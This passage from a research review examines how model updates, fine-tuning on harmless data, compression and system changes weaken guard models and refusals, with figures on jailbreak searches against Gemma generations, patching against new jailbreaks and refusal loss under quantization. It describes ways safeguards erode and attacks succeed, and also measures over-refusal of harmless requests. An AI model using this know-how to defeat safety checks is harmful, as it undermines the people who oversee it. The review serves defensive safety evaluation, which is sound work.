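- The $\beta$ term pulls the model towards the old one, but only on attacked images that the old model still labels correctly.

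The three weights add up to 1, so if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, then $\gamma = 0.1$. The condition in the $\beta$ term is looser than the definition of a robustness negative flip. It requires only that the old model withstand this one attacked image, which the attack found against the model being trained. Another attack might still fool the old model.

On the update from model 2 to model 5, the remedy reduced the number of lost images from 105 to 97. Over the ten CIFAR-10 updates, it reduced the average robustness negative flip rate from 4.92% to 4.74%, a difference of about four images in 2,000. In three of the ten updates, the new model lost more images with the remedy than with plain replacement, and in the worst of these the rate rose from 4.00% to 5.00%. The remedy also slightly raised average robust error. Its benefit was clearer on unaltered images, where ordinary negative flips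 fell by one percentage point.

The results on ImageNet were better. The robustness negative flip rate fell in all four updates, from an average of 2.44% to 1.88%, and so did robust error. The team then applied the remedy to the four updates in sequence, using each result as the old model for the next step. At each step, between 1.6% and 2.0% of the images lost their protection. These losses are relative to the previous version, so as many as 7.2% of the images could have lost their protection at some point in the sequence.

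Angioni and colleagues also prove that adding a limit on flips does not slow a model's improvement with more training data. The proof assumes that training finds the best available model, and it covers averages over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular image will stay protected. In the reported results, the remedy avoids the collapse that positive-congruent training causes, but most of the flips remain.

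### Why an operator might give up robustness

Robust classifiers tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which gives operators a reason to choose a less robust version. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset. The robust classifiers were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the attack limit.

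Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers have stronger designs. When Bunzel compared only robust models that had a published ordinary version with exactly the same design, the average gap was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. On ImageNet, where all 30 robust models had such a match, it was 8.5 points. Even these gaps are not due only to adversarial training, because the ordinary accuracies came from published papers and public model collections that used different training methods. The loss of accuracy has also been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

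These figures are for images and can't be applied to guards that read text, but the incentive is similar. Users notice a guard's mistakes on harmless requests every day, whereas lost robustness may go unnoticed until someone attacks. Bunzel argues that developers should publish the accuracy gap so that operators can weigh it. An operator who sees only that gap, and has no attack results for the new version, will tend to choose the more accurate model.

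### Four generations of Gemma

Language models do not always become harder to attack with each release. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. An automated search started with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, disguised them in different ways, and repeatedly altered the attempts that worked best. It saved the strongest attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rate is the share of saved attacks that produced an answer a judge model labelled as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per model.

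| Model | Attack success after search | Success of plain requests | Cybercrime, after search | Misinformation, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

The first version of the paper gave much higher rates, including 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. Those figures counted all answers that weren't refusals, even harmless ones. Mitra corrected the definition in November 2026 and now reports the old figures as non-refusal rates. By either measure, Gemma 3 is the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest.

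All three searches against Gemma 3 produced higher success rates than any search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for a statistically significant result. Comparing two models gives six results, which can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those splits completely separate the high results from the low ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Gemma 3 also answered about twice as many of the plain requests as Gemma 2 did, which provides some further support for a difference between them.

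The change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 is the closest parallel to a robustness negative flip. Overall attack success fell from 19.0% to 12.3%, and success on cybercrime fell to almost zero, but success on misinformation rose from 16.7% to 52.8%. The size of that increase is uncertain because Gemma 4's misinformation figure had a standard deviation of 31 points across runs. The judge's labels may also be unreliable, since a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 sampled answers that the judge had called harmful.

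The four models also differ in size, training data and design, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the weakness in Gemma 3. Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed what the model had learned about refusing harmful text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to attack, so image input doesn't necessarily cause such a loss.

Mitra's replay test shows that testing a new model with old attacks can be misleading. Attacks saved from the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for attacks developed against Gemma 3. A tester who replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to less than 7% and might have concluded that the new model was safer.

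### Training on newly found attacks

Many updates to guards are patches, in which developers train the guard on an attack that has just succeeded. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with very few examples. They took one successful jailbreak of each of six kinds and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and harmless conversations, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

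The patched guard reduced the success of new jailbreaks of the same six kinds by 99.6% on average. Against variants that changed the method, such as a different encoding, the reduction was 93.6%. When the team trained only on the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it used all the imitations. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, although the team notes that it measured these refusals on the same collection of conversations the guard had trained on.

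These are large gains for one example per attack, and a developer could achieve them quickly. But the team chose the variants in advance, and nobody attacked the patched guard directly. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues suggest that it would probably do worse if someone did. Peng and colleagues warn that fast patching is a poor defence where a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the patch comes only after an attack has succeeded.

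The experiment trained the guard on all six kinds of attack together, whereas real attacks arrive one after another. A neural network trained only on new material often loses earlier skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small guard on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn and report that it detected 100% of held-out examples. They conclude that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but they tested each kind right after the update that taught it. The result shows that the guard learned all ten kinds, but not that it still recognised the first after learning the tenth.

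They did check whether the guard could still classify ordinary prompts. After updates that changed all of its weights, its F1 score on these was 80%. After updates that trained only a small set of added weights and left the originals fixed, the score was 85%. The test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, a guard that flagged every prompt would score

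$$\frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} \approx 80.3\%,$$

and it would also catch 100% of the jailbreaks. The fully retrained guard may therefore have learned to flag nearly everything. The version with added weights did better than that, but by only about five points.

A guard in commercial use provides better evidence about forgetting. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates to a guard from Sangfor, a Chinese security company, between April and June 2026. Each responded to a threat that the guard had missed in customer traffic, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese or requests for help with gambling. For each update, the developers retrained the original base model on the new examples and those they had kept from all earlier rounds. This took 16 to 24 hours per threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's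 manual process.

Retraining on everything prevented most of the forgetting. After the sixth update, the guard's F1 score on each of the first five threats was within 0.6 points of its score right after the update for that threat. Scores on other tests varied more. On a set of classical-Chinese attacks that the team reproduced from published work, the score ranged from 91.7% to 97.3% over the same updates. The update for gambling lowered the score on a general moderation benchmark from 77.8% to 73.8%, and later updates recovered most of the loss.

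The fifth update, for role-play attacks, shows that repairing old protections can weaken the guard against another threat. After the first stage of training, scores on the four earlier threats dropped by 1.5 to 2 points. A corrective stage, which trained the guard further on all its accumulated data with heavier penalties for missed threats, brought those scores back to within half a point of their previous levels or above them. The same stage lowered the score on a sixth threat, which the guard had not yet trained on, from 73.2% to 68.7%, a loss that a test limited to known threats would have missed.

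Sangfor's release rule is also fairly permissive. A new version can be released if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Because the rule compares each version only with the one before it, a guard could lose four points on the same threat in each of five updates and pass every time, despite a total loss of 20 points. An update could also pass while letting through some attacks the old version stopped, because F1 summarizes performance over a whole test set and gains elsewhere in the set can offset those losses.

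## Why can retraining on harmless data weaken a safety model?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, and the loss for a new task usually contains no term for old protections. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on a set $D$ of harmless medical questions $x$ and good answers $y$. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

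where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Because $D$ contains no harmful requests, a model that refuses all of them and a model that grants all of them can have exactly the same loss. Medical answers and refusals also depend on many of the same weights. An update that makes a medical answer more likely can therefore make a refusal less likely, and nothing in the loss reverses the change.

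This weakening is a form of catastrophic forgetting, which can also affect guards that learn one kind of attack after another. Harmless data leaves refusals unpractised, and it can also teach the model to comply, because nearly every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer. The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an experiment in which safety suffered more when ordinary training came after safety training than when it came before. Operators who adapt a finished model usually have to train in the worse order, because its developer has already done the safety training.

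### Refusals that depend on the first few words

According to Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. More surprisingly, they found that ordinary instruction data also weakened it, including Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers that many later studies have used.

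In 2024 Qi and another group of colleagues suggested that this happens because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, but after "Sure" the model tends to go on helping, because safety training has changed the later tokens much less.

A simple calculation shows why such a protection is fragile. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model opens with a refusal instead of a helpful phrase, so that

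$$p(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose $z$, the log-odds that a model refuses, is 4, so the model refuses 98% of the time. If fine-tuning on helpful answers lowers $z$ by 3, the model still refuses 73% of the time, but if it lowers $z$ by 5, the rate falls to 27%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a moderate shift at the start of an answer can change the rest of it.

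Later research looked at which harmless data does the most damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one study that attributed the damage to examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, and another that found larger losses after training on long chains of reasoning. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs harmless requests that a model used to refuse with harmless answers, and examines when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests. An operator trying to reduce false positives might collect very similar data.

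### Three guard models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tested whether guard models have the same weakness. They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard with three passes over 2,000 random Alpaca examples. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate refusal or compliance, counting output that matched neither as ambiguous. Granite Guardian refused 17 of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

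The team then measured how well each guard's activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It treated the activations for each prompt as a point and calculated

$$\text{Fisher score} = \frac{\|\mu^{h} - \mu^{b}\|}{\sigma^{h} + \sigma^{b}}.$$

Here $\mu^h$ and $\mu^b$ are the centres of the harmful and harmless groups, and $\sigma^h$ and $\sigma^b$ measure how widely each group is spread. A high score means the two groups are compact and far apart, while a score of zero means their centres coincide. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of the points before and after training. It is 1 if the relative distances between prompts are unchanged, even if all the points have moved, and 0 if none of the old arrangement remains.

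To protect this arrangement, Hossain and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{\ell} \Big\| \hat{F}_\ell \odot U_\ell^{\top}\big(h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

The difference $h_\ell(x;\theta) - h_\ell(x;\theta_0)$ is how far the activations for a safety prompt $x$ have moved in layer $\ell$ since the start of fine-tuning. $U_\ell$ picks out the movement along 32 directions that the team chose because they help separate harmful from harmless prompts. The weights $\hat{F}_\ell$ penalise movement more in directions where the activations are larger. The factor $\lambda_t$ sets the penalty's overall strength and rises when learning the task and preserving safety pull the model's weights in opposite directions.

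With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts (75%). The table compares each original guard with its two fine-tuned versions.

| Guard and version | Refusals, out of 20 | Ambiguous outputs, out of 20 | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 17 | 3 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian, ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, with the penalty | 15 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
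| Llama Guard 3, original | 1 | 18 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the penalty | 5 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, original | 7 | 13 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard, ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 18 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, with the penalty | 4 | 16 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues explain Granite Guardian's collapse with their specialisation hypothesis. They suggest that a guard encodes the difference between harmful and harmless content in a few directions, which is efficient but makes the guard easy to damage.

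### How much does the guard experiment show?

Even with 20 prompts, the drop from 17 refusals to none is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 17 and 15 could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty restored all the lost refusals. The paper also doesn't specify whether the 20 test prompts were among the 38 harmful prompts used in the penalty. If they were, the 75% refusal rate may overstate how well the penalty works on new prompts.

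Keyword matching is a bigger problem, because a working Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" rather than refusing requests. It classed 18 of the original Llama Guard's 20 outputs as ambiguous. By this measure, fine-tuning improved Llama Guard, from one refusal to three. The test probably measured how the guards respond when used as chatbots, which may differ from how well they classify prompts.

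Granite Guardian's results also resemble those of a broken model. Its Fisher score, its CKA and the distance between its two groups all fell to 0.00, which would happen if the model computed the same activations for every prompt. A numerical fault in that training run could have caused this. The test was probably sound, because the run with the penalty produced a working model. However, the paper gives no results on harmless prompts that would help rule out a fault.

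An operator who wants to specialise a guard is also unlikely to choose Alpaca, because it trains a model to carry out instructions rather than classify them. The operator would normally use prompts with labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", which would continue training the guard to classify prompts.

The practical effect would also depend on how the surrounding system handles unreadable verdicts. All 20 outputs from the fine-tuned Granite Guardian were ambiguous, so a system that blocks any prompt without a readable verdict would have blocked every harmful prompt. It would probably have blocked most harmless ones too, and the operator would soon have noticed. A system that allows prompts without a readable verdict would have had no working guard.

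The results for WildGuard are less dramatic but come from a larger test. Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's responses to prompts from four benchmarks. The share judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate on all four benchmarks, most on AdvBench, from 14% to 27%. This is better evidence that ordinary instruction data weakened WildGuard's refusals, but it still doesn't measure how well WildGuard labels other people's prompts.

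The team concludes that operators should monitor measures such as the Fisher score and CKA because they predict behaviour better than the distance the activations have moved. The evidence from three models is mixed. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell from seven to one, and its CKA matched that of Llama Guard, whose refusals increased. Adjusting the penalty's strength, $\lambda_t$, also had little chance to affect the results. The run had about 188 updates, $\lambda_t$ was recalculated every 20, and smoothing limited its total change to at most about a quarter.

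### Guards trained on labelled prompts

Guards trained on labelled prompts can fail in a way that is harder to notice. *PromptSleuth* (2025) fine-tuned Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta. The original detector raised no false alarms but missed 177 malicious prompts, while the fine-tuned version classified the whole dataset correctly. But when the researchers changed the content of the attacks and kept their structure, the fine-tuned version missed 85 of 100. They didn't test the original detector on the changed attacks, so fine-tuning may have failed to help against them rather than made the detector worse.

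*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in fine-tuned classifiers with 400 million parameters. They were less accurate on jailbreaks, often flagged harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and lost 8 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on prompts in capital letters. None of these weaknesses showed up when the classifiers were tested on prompts like those in the training data.

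Forgetting can also occur when a developer adds new categories of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) finds that the average F1 score rose from 0.294 to 0.605 across four generations of Llama Guard. But it warns of "risk forgetting", in which training on new risks weakens a guard on common ones, and recommends scoring the two groups separately.

Two proposed designs try to prevent this kind of forgetting. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains a separate expert model for each new threat and leaves the existing experts unchanged. Of the existing parts, only the router, which sends each prompt to an expert, needs retraining. The old experts can't lose what they learned, but the retrained router might send them fewer of the prompts they handle well.

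The guard in *BabelSafe* (2026) instead receives the policy rules as part of its input, so it relies less on remembering them. After an update that added new rules, its F1 score on short queries was 0.97 for both old and new rules. This suggests that it forgot little, but comparing its scores on the old rules before and after the update would be stronger evidence.

### Does similar training data do more damage?

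Hsiung and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on how closely the new data resembles the original safety data. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the team trained its own chat models from Llama 2. It gave some models the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data and others the least similar, judging similarity by comparing a model's activations on the two sets of data. The team then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, and counted harmful answers to a set of harmful requests.

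The models usually ended up less safe when their safety data resembled the data they were later trained on. With 5,000 safety examples, the smaller Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time after training on Alpaca if its safety data had been similar to Alpaca, and 39.7% if it had been dissimilar. The paper's explanation is that safety training on a narrow range of examples overfits, so later training on similar material disrupts it more easily.

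The largest difference was between the two 13-billion-parameter models after training on SAMSum, when their rates were 80.3% and 70.0%. Part of that 10.3-point gap existed before the training, when the rates were 16.7% and 10.3%. Training therefore raised the rates by about 64 and 60 points, a difference of only about four points.

Increasing the amount of safety data helped more than choosing less similar data. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 13-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time after training on SAMSum. Mixing safety examples into the later training also had a large effect. For the smaller model with the full safety set, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the SAMSum data reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7%. Choosing less similar safety data looks like a useful extra measure, but the experiments don't support relying on it alone.

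### Filtering out the harmful-in-effect examples

An operator can also remove the examples that are likely to do the most damage. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first examined what fine-tuning had changed inside Llama 3 8B. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate, so the model could apparently still recognise a harmful request. But the activations had shifted in a direction associated with complying. When Granite Guardian collapsed, by contrast, its activations no longer separated the two kinds of prompt at all.

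DataShield uses this shift to score training examples before fine-tuning begins:

1. Collect 100 harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one refusal.
2. In each layer, subtract the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction.
3. Choose the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of answer most clearly.
4. Give each training example a score for how far its answer would move the model in the compliance direction, compared with the model's own answer.
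5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

The score for an example with request $x$ and training answer $y'$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $h$ gives the average activations over an answer in the chosen layer, $y$ is the model's own answer and $v$ is the compliance direction with length 1. To save time, Zhang and colleagues approximate $h(y)$ by the activations at the end of the request, so the model doesn't have to write an answer for every example.

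The scores predicted surprisingly well which examples within the same harmless dataset would make the model less safe. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 12.8% of the requests in one benchmark. Training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores raised the rate to 63.8%, while training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced it to 1.5%. With Dolly, another instruction dataset, the two rates were 91.0% and 2.0%. The drop from 12.8% to 2.0% or less could mean that the low-scoring examples made the model refuse more requests in general.

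An ordinary guard model did not reliably find the damaging examples. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard 3 rated safest raised the rate of harmful answers to 66.8%, compared with 37.0% for 1,000 random Dolly examples. An operator who screens training data for harmful content could therefore approve a dataset that greatly weakens the model's safety, because the content itself is harmless.

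In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and removed the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the same benchmark.

| Model and training data | Before training | All examples | After removing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
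| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |

Filtering helped every time, but three of the four models still gave harmful answers about three to five times as often as before retraining. Filtering a fixed 20% is evidently too little for some datasets. The team reports similar gains for Qwen2.5 7B, but some of the Qwen results for Dolly are identical to Llama 3 results for other methods, which suggests a copying error.

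### Adding a term for the old protection

Another remedy is to change the training loss so that it preserves the model's earlier protections. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in turn, in all six possible orders: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. With ordinary training, both models answered more harmful requests after every sequence than at the start, and the share they answered depended a good deal on which task came last.

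They then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task and trained with

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{distil}}.$$

The replay term rewards the model for reproducing a prepared answer to each safety example, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't. The distillation term penalises differences between the model's output scores on these examples and the original model's. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero turns off the corresponding term, so the team could measure each term's effect separately.

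On Mistral, replay alone cut harmful answers to an average of 51.1 points below the original rate, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that merely look dangerous by 53.4 points. Distillation alone reduced harmful answers by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. Replay made the model much stricter, while distillation mostly preserved its original behavior, including its mistakes. An operator who is satisfied with a model's existing policy therefore has good reason to prefer distillation. The models' scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so someone who checked only those scores would have missed the increase in needless refusals.

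Training on the new task by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may also reduce the damage. In this method, the model writes its own answers to mathematics or programming problems, and a program rewards the correct ones. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Qwen2.5 trained this way on five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 in all, and found them about as safe as the originals or safer.

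Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a model has several styles of answer, and let $s$ be the probability that a style is safe and $g$ the probability that it earns the reward. Training multiplies how often the model uses each style by a factor proportional to $w = e^{g/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The average safety then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

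For example, suppose a model gives half its answers in a cautious style that is safe 95% of the time and half in an eager style that is safe 60% of the time, for an average of 77.5%. If retraining rewards both styles equally often, the mix stays the same. If it rewards eager answers more often and doubles the ratio of eager to cautious answers, eager answers become two thirds of the total and average safety falls to 71.7%.

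However, the proof doesn't rule out forgetting. It treats the ideal response to each prompt separately, while forgetting occurs because the model uses the same weights for different prompts. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they used plain harmful prompts that no attacker had adjusted.

Developers could also make the original safety training more durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) searches for weights that can later change slightly with little loss of safety. In its tests on Mistral and Qwen2.5, this method preserved more of the safety reward during later training on Alpaca. Operators who receive a finished model can't use the method themselves, but they may benefit if the developer used it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that operators repair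 a fine-tuned model by copying a pattern associated with refusals from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned ones.

Checking whether that refusal pattern is intact does not reliably show whether a model is safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replay changed Mistral's refusal pattern more than distillation did, yet the model answered fewer harmful requests after replay. Llama, after replay, mostly kept refusing even when they removed the pattern from its activations. These results are another reason to doubt Hossain and colleagues' advice to rely on internal measures, and operators still need to test the model's behavior.

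### Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks

Most of these studies tested models with plain harmful requests, even those that call their results attack success rates. A model may refuse a plain request but still comply with a jailbreak, and it may start answering some plain requests it used to refuse while remaining about as easy to attack as before. Testers have to attack the model both before and after an update to see whether the update reduced its resistance.

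Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, did this for model merging, a way to add a skill without further training. Someone takes a specialist version of a model, subtracts the original weights, and adds a fraction of the difference to another copy:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was. On 50 plain requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 24% and Llama 3.1 8B to 20%, so the two looked about equally safe. A gradient-based search for attacks raised Qwen's rate to 48% but Llama's only to 22%.

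Merging in a mathematics specialist did not make either model easier to attack. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the search succeeded on 28% of requests to the merged Qwen model and 12% to the merged Llama model, both lower than before merging. The merged models also gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that drop to how one judge scored copyright requests.

The original model needs the same test, as the results for Gemma 2 9B show. After the mathematics merge, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, but to 60% when the team used the best of six public jailbreak templates. The merge hadn't caused this weakness, because the same templates had succeeded 64% of the time on the original.

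Other additions to Qwen2.5 7B had different effects on plain refusals and on resistance to attack:

| Added to the model | Harmful answers, 400 plain requests | Harmful answers under attack, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 48% |
| Programming specialist | 24% | 50% |
| Version trained on Alpaca | 28% | 52% |
| Version with refusals deliberately removed | 46% | 54% |
| Version deliberately retrained not to refuse | 47% | 62% |

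With the two harmless additions, the attack succeeded on one and two more requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. A real increase of several percentage points could also go unnoticed in so small a sample, and the totals could hide robustness negative flips. Deliberately removing refusals more than doubled harmful answers to plain requests, but the attack succeeded on only three more requests. It had already succeeded on 24 of the 50 with the original model, so there was less protection left to lose.

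These figures come from a short, 100-step search, and nobody designed an attack around a particular merged model. They still suggest that harmless merging had little effect on attack resistance in Qwen. Plain refusals predicted that resistance poorly, both before and after merging.

### Compression

Compression can weaken a model's refusals without any new training data. Quantization, for example, lowers a model's numerical precision, which slightly shifts its outputs. If the model was only slightly more likely to refuse than to give a helpful answer, this can make the helpful answer more likely.

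The effect of compression on refusals depends heavily on the model and the compression method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and various formats. With the milder formats, which use roughly five to eight bits per weight, refusal rates changed by less than three percentage points, according to a judge model. With two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in seven of 11 versions. A standard measure of text quality stayed about the same or improved in those seven, so an operator who checked only text quality would have approved them all. The largest loss was in the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters.

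The number of bits doesn't fully explain the loss, because another 4-bit format in the same study changed refusals by less than three points in every model. The internal refusal pattern didn't reveal the problem either, because it was almost unchanged in all the AWQ and GPTQ versions that Kadadekar examined.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, got a different result for AWQ. The original Qwen3 4B model complied with 14.7% of 300 harmful requests, compared with 11.0% for the AWQ version, 13.3% for an 8-bit version and 19.0% for a simpler 4-bit version. These differences are small for 300 requests. In the smaller 1.7B model, the simpler 4-bit format raised compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the answers were incoherent and repetitive, so many may have been useless to an attacker.

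Other studies also found smaller losses in larger models. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised harmful answers by 3.0 and 4.4 points on two benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters, but slightly lowered them for one with 13 billion. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) measured how often pruned models answered harmful prompts that the originals had refused. With 20% of the weights removed, the rate was 14% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 4% for one with 8 billion. Factors other than size also matter, since the rate was no higher than 2% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

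Further training can repair a compressed guard. Meta made *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) by pruning and quantizing a small guard and training it to imitate a larger one. It took up about a seventh of the memory of the uncompressed 1B guard and had a better F1 score and false positive rate in English and in five of eight other languages. These scores are averages over ordinary test prompts, so they don't measure how well the guard resists attack.

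Fewer studies have attacked models before and after compression. Agnihotri and colleagues ran an automated search for an attack that would work on the 4-bit Qwen3 4B model but not on the original. They tested the attack on 426 new requests, using a different judge from their earlier test. It raised the compressed model's rate of harmful answers only slightly, from 44.1% to 46.2%. Without an attack, the original model's rate on the same requests was 35.9%, so compression increased harmful answers more than the attack did.

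Compression can even improve resistance if the developer chooses which weights to remove with that goal in mind. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights associated with unsafe answers from models with weak safety training. The pruned models gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests and under four kinds of automated attack, and remained competitive on ordinary tasks.

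## How can a guard fail when only the system around it changes?

An operator can leave a guard's weights alone and still weaken it, because its verdicts depend on more than those weights. A probe, for example, flags a request $x$ if

$$s_\phi\big(h_\theta(T(x))\big) > \tau.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the probe's weights, $T$ for the formatting that turns a request into the text the main model reads, $h_\theta$ for the activations the main model computes from that text, and $\tau$ for the threshold. Retraining the probe changes only $\phi$. A new main model changes $\theta$, and a new prompt template changes $T$. A guard that reads text doesn't use $h_\theta$, but it still depends on the format and the threshold. If it checks answers, it also depends on the model that writes them. Its test score is an average over particular inputs, so the score may no longer apply once people use the service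 for other purposes or in other languages.

### How large is a disturbance of 0.02?

The most alarming result about changes to the main model comes from *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. Each embedding consisted of a Qwen model's activations at the last token, scaled to length 1 as a vector. To imitate an update of the Qwen model, the team altered the embeddings of the test comments and left the classifiers unchanged.

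The paper measured the damage with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 100% for a perfect classifier and 50% for guessing. According to the paper, a disturbance of $\sigma = 0.02$, which it describes as a turn of about one degree, cut the ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. Of the resulting errors, 72% had a confidence above 80%. If a one-degree turn were really enough to do this, almost any update could disable a probe.

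The angle depends on what the 0.02 refers to. A disturbance with a total length of 0.02, at right angles to the embedding, turns it by about 1.1 degrees. But if each of $d$ coordinates receives its own random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise adds up:

$$\text{length} \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{angle} \approx \arctan\big(\sigma\sqrt{d}\big).$$

| Disturbance | Total length | Angle |
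|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in total | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates | 0.60 | 31° |
| 0.02 in each of 1,024 coordinates | 0.64 | 33° |
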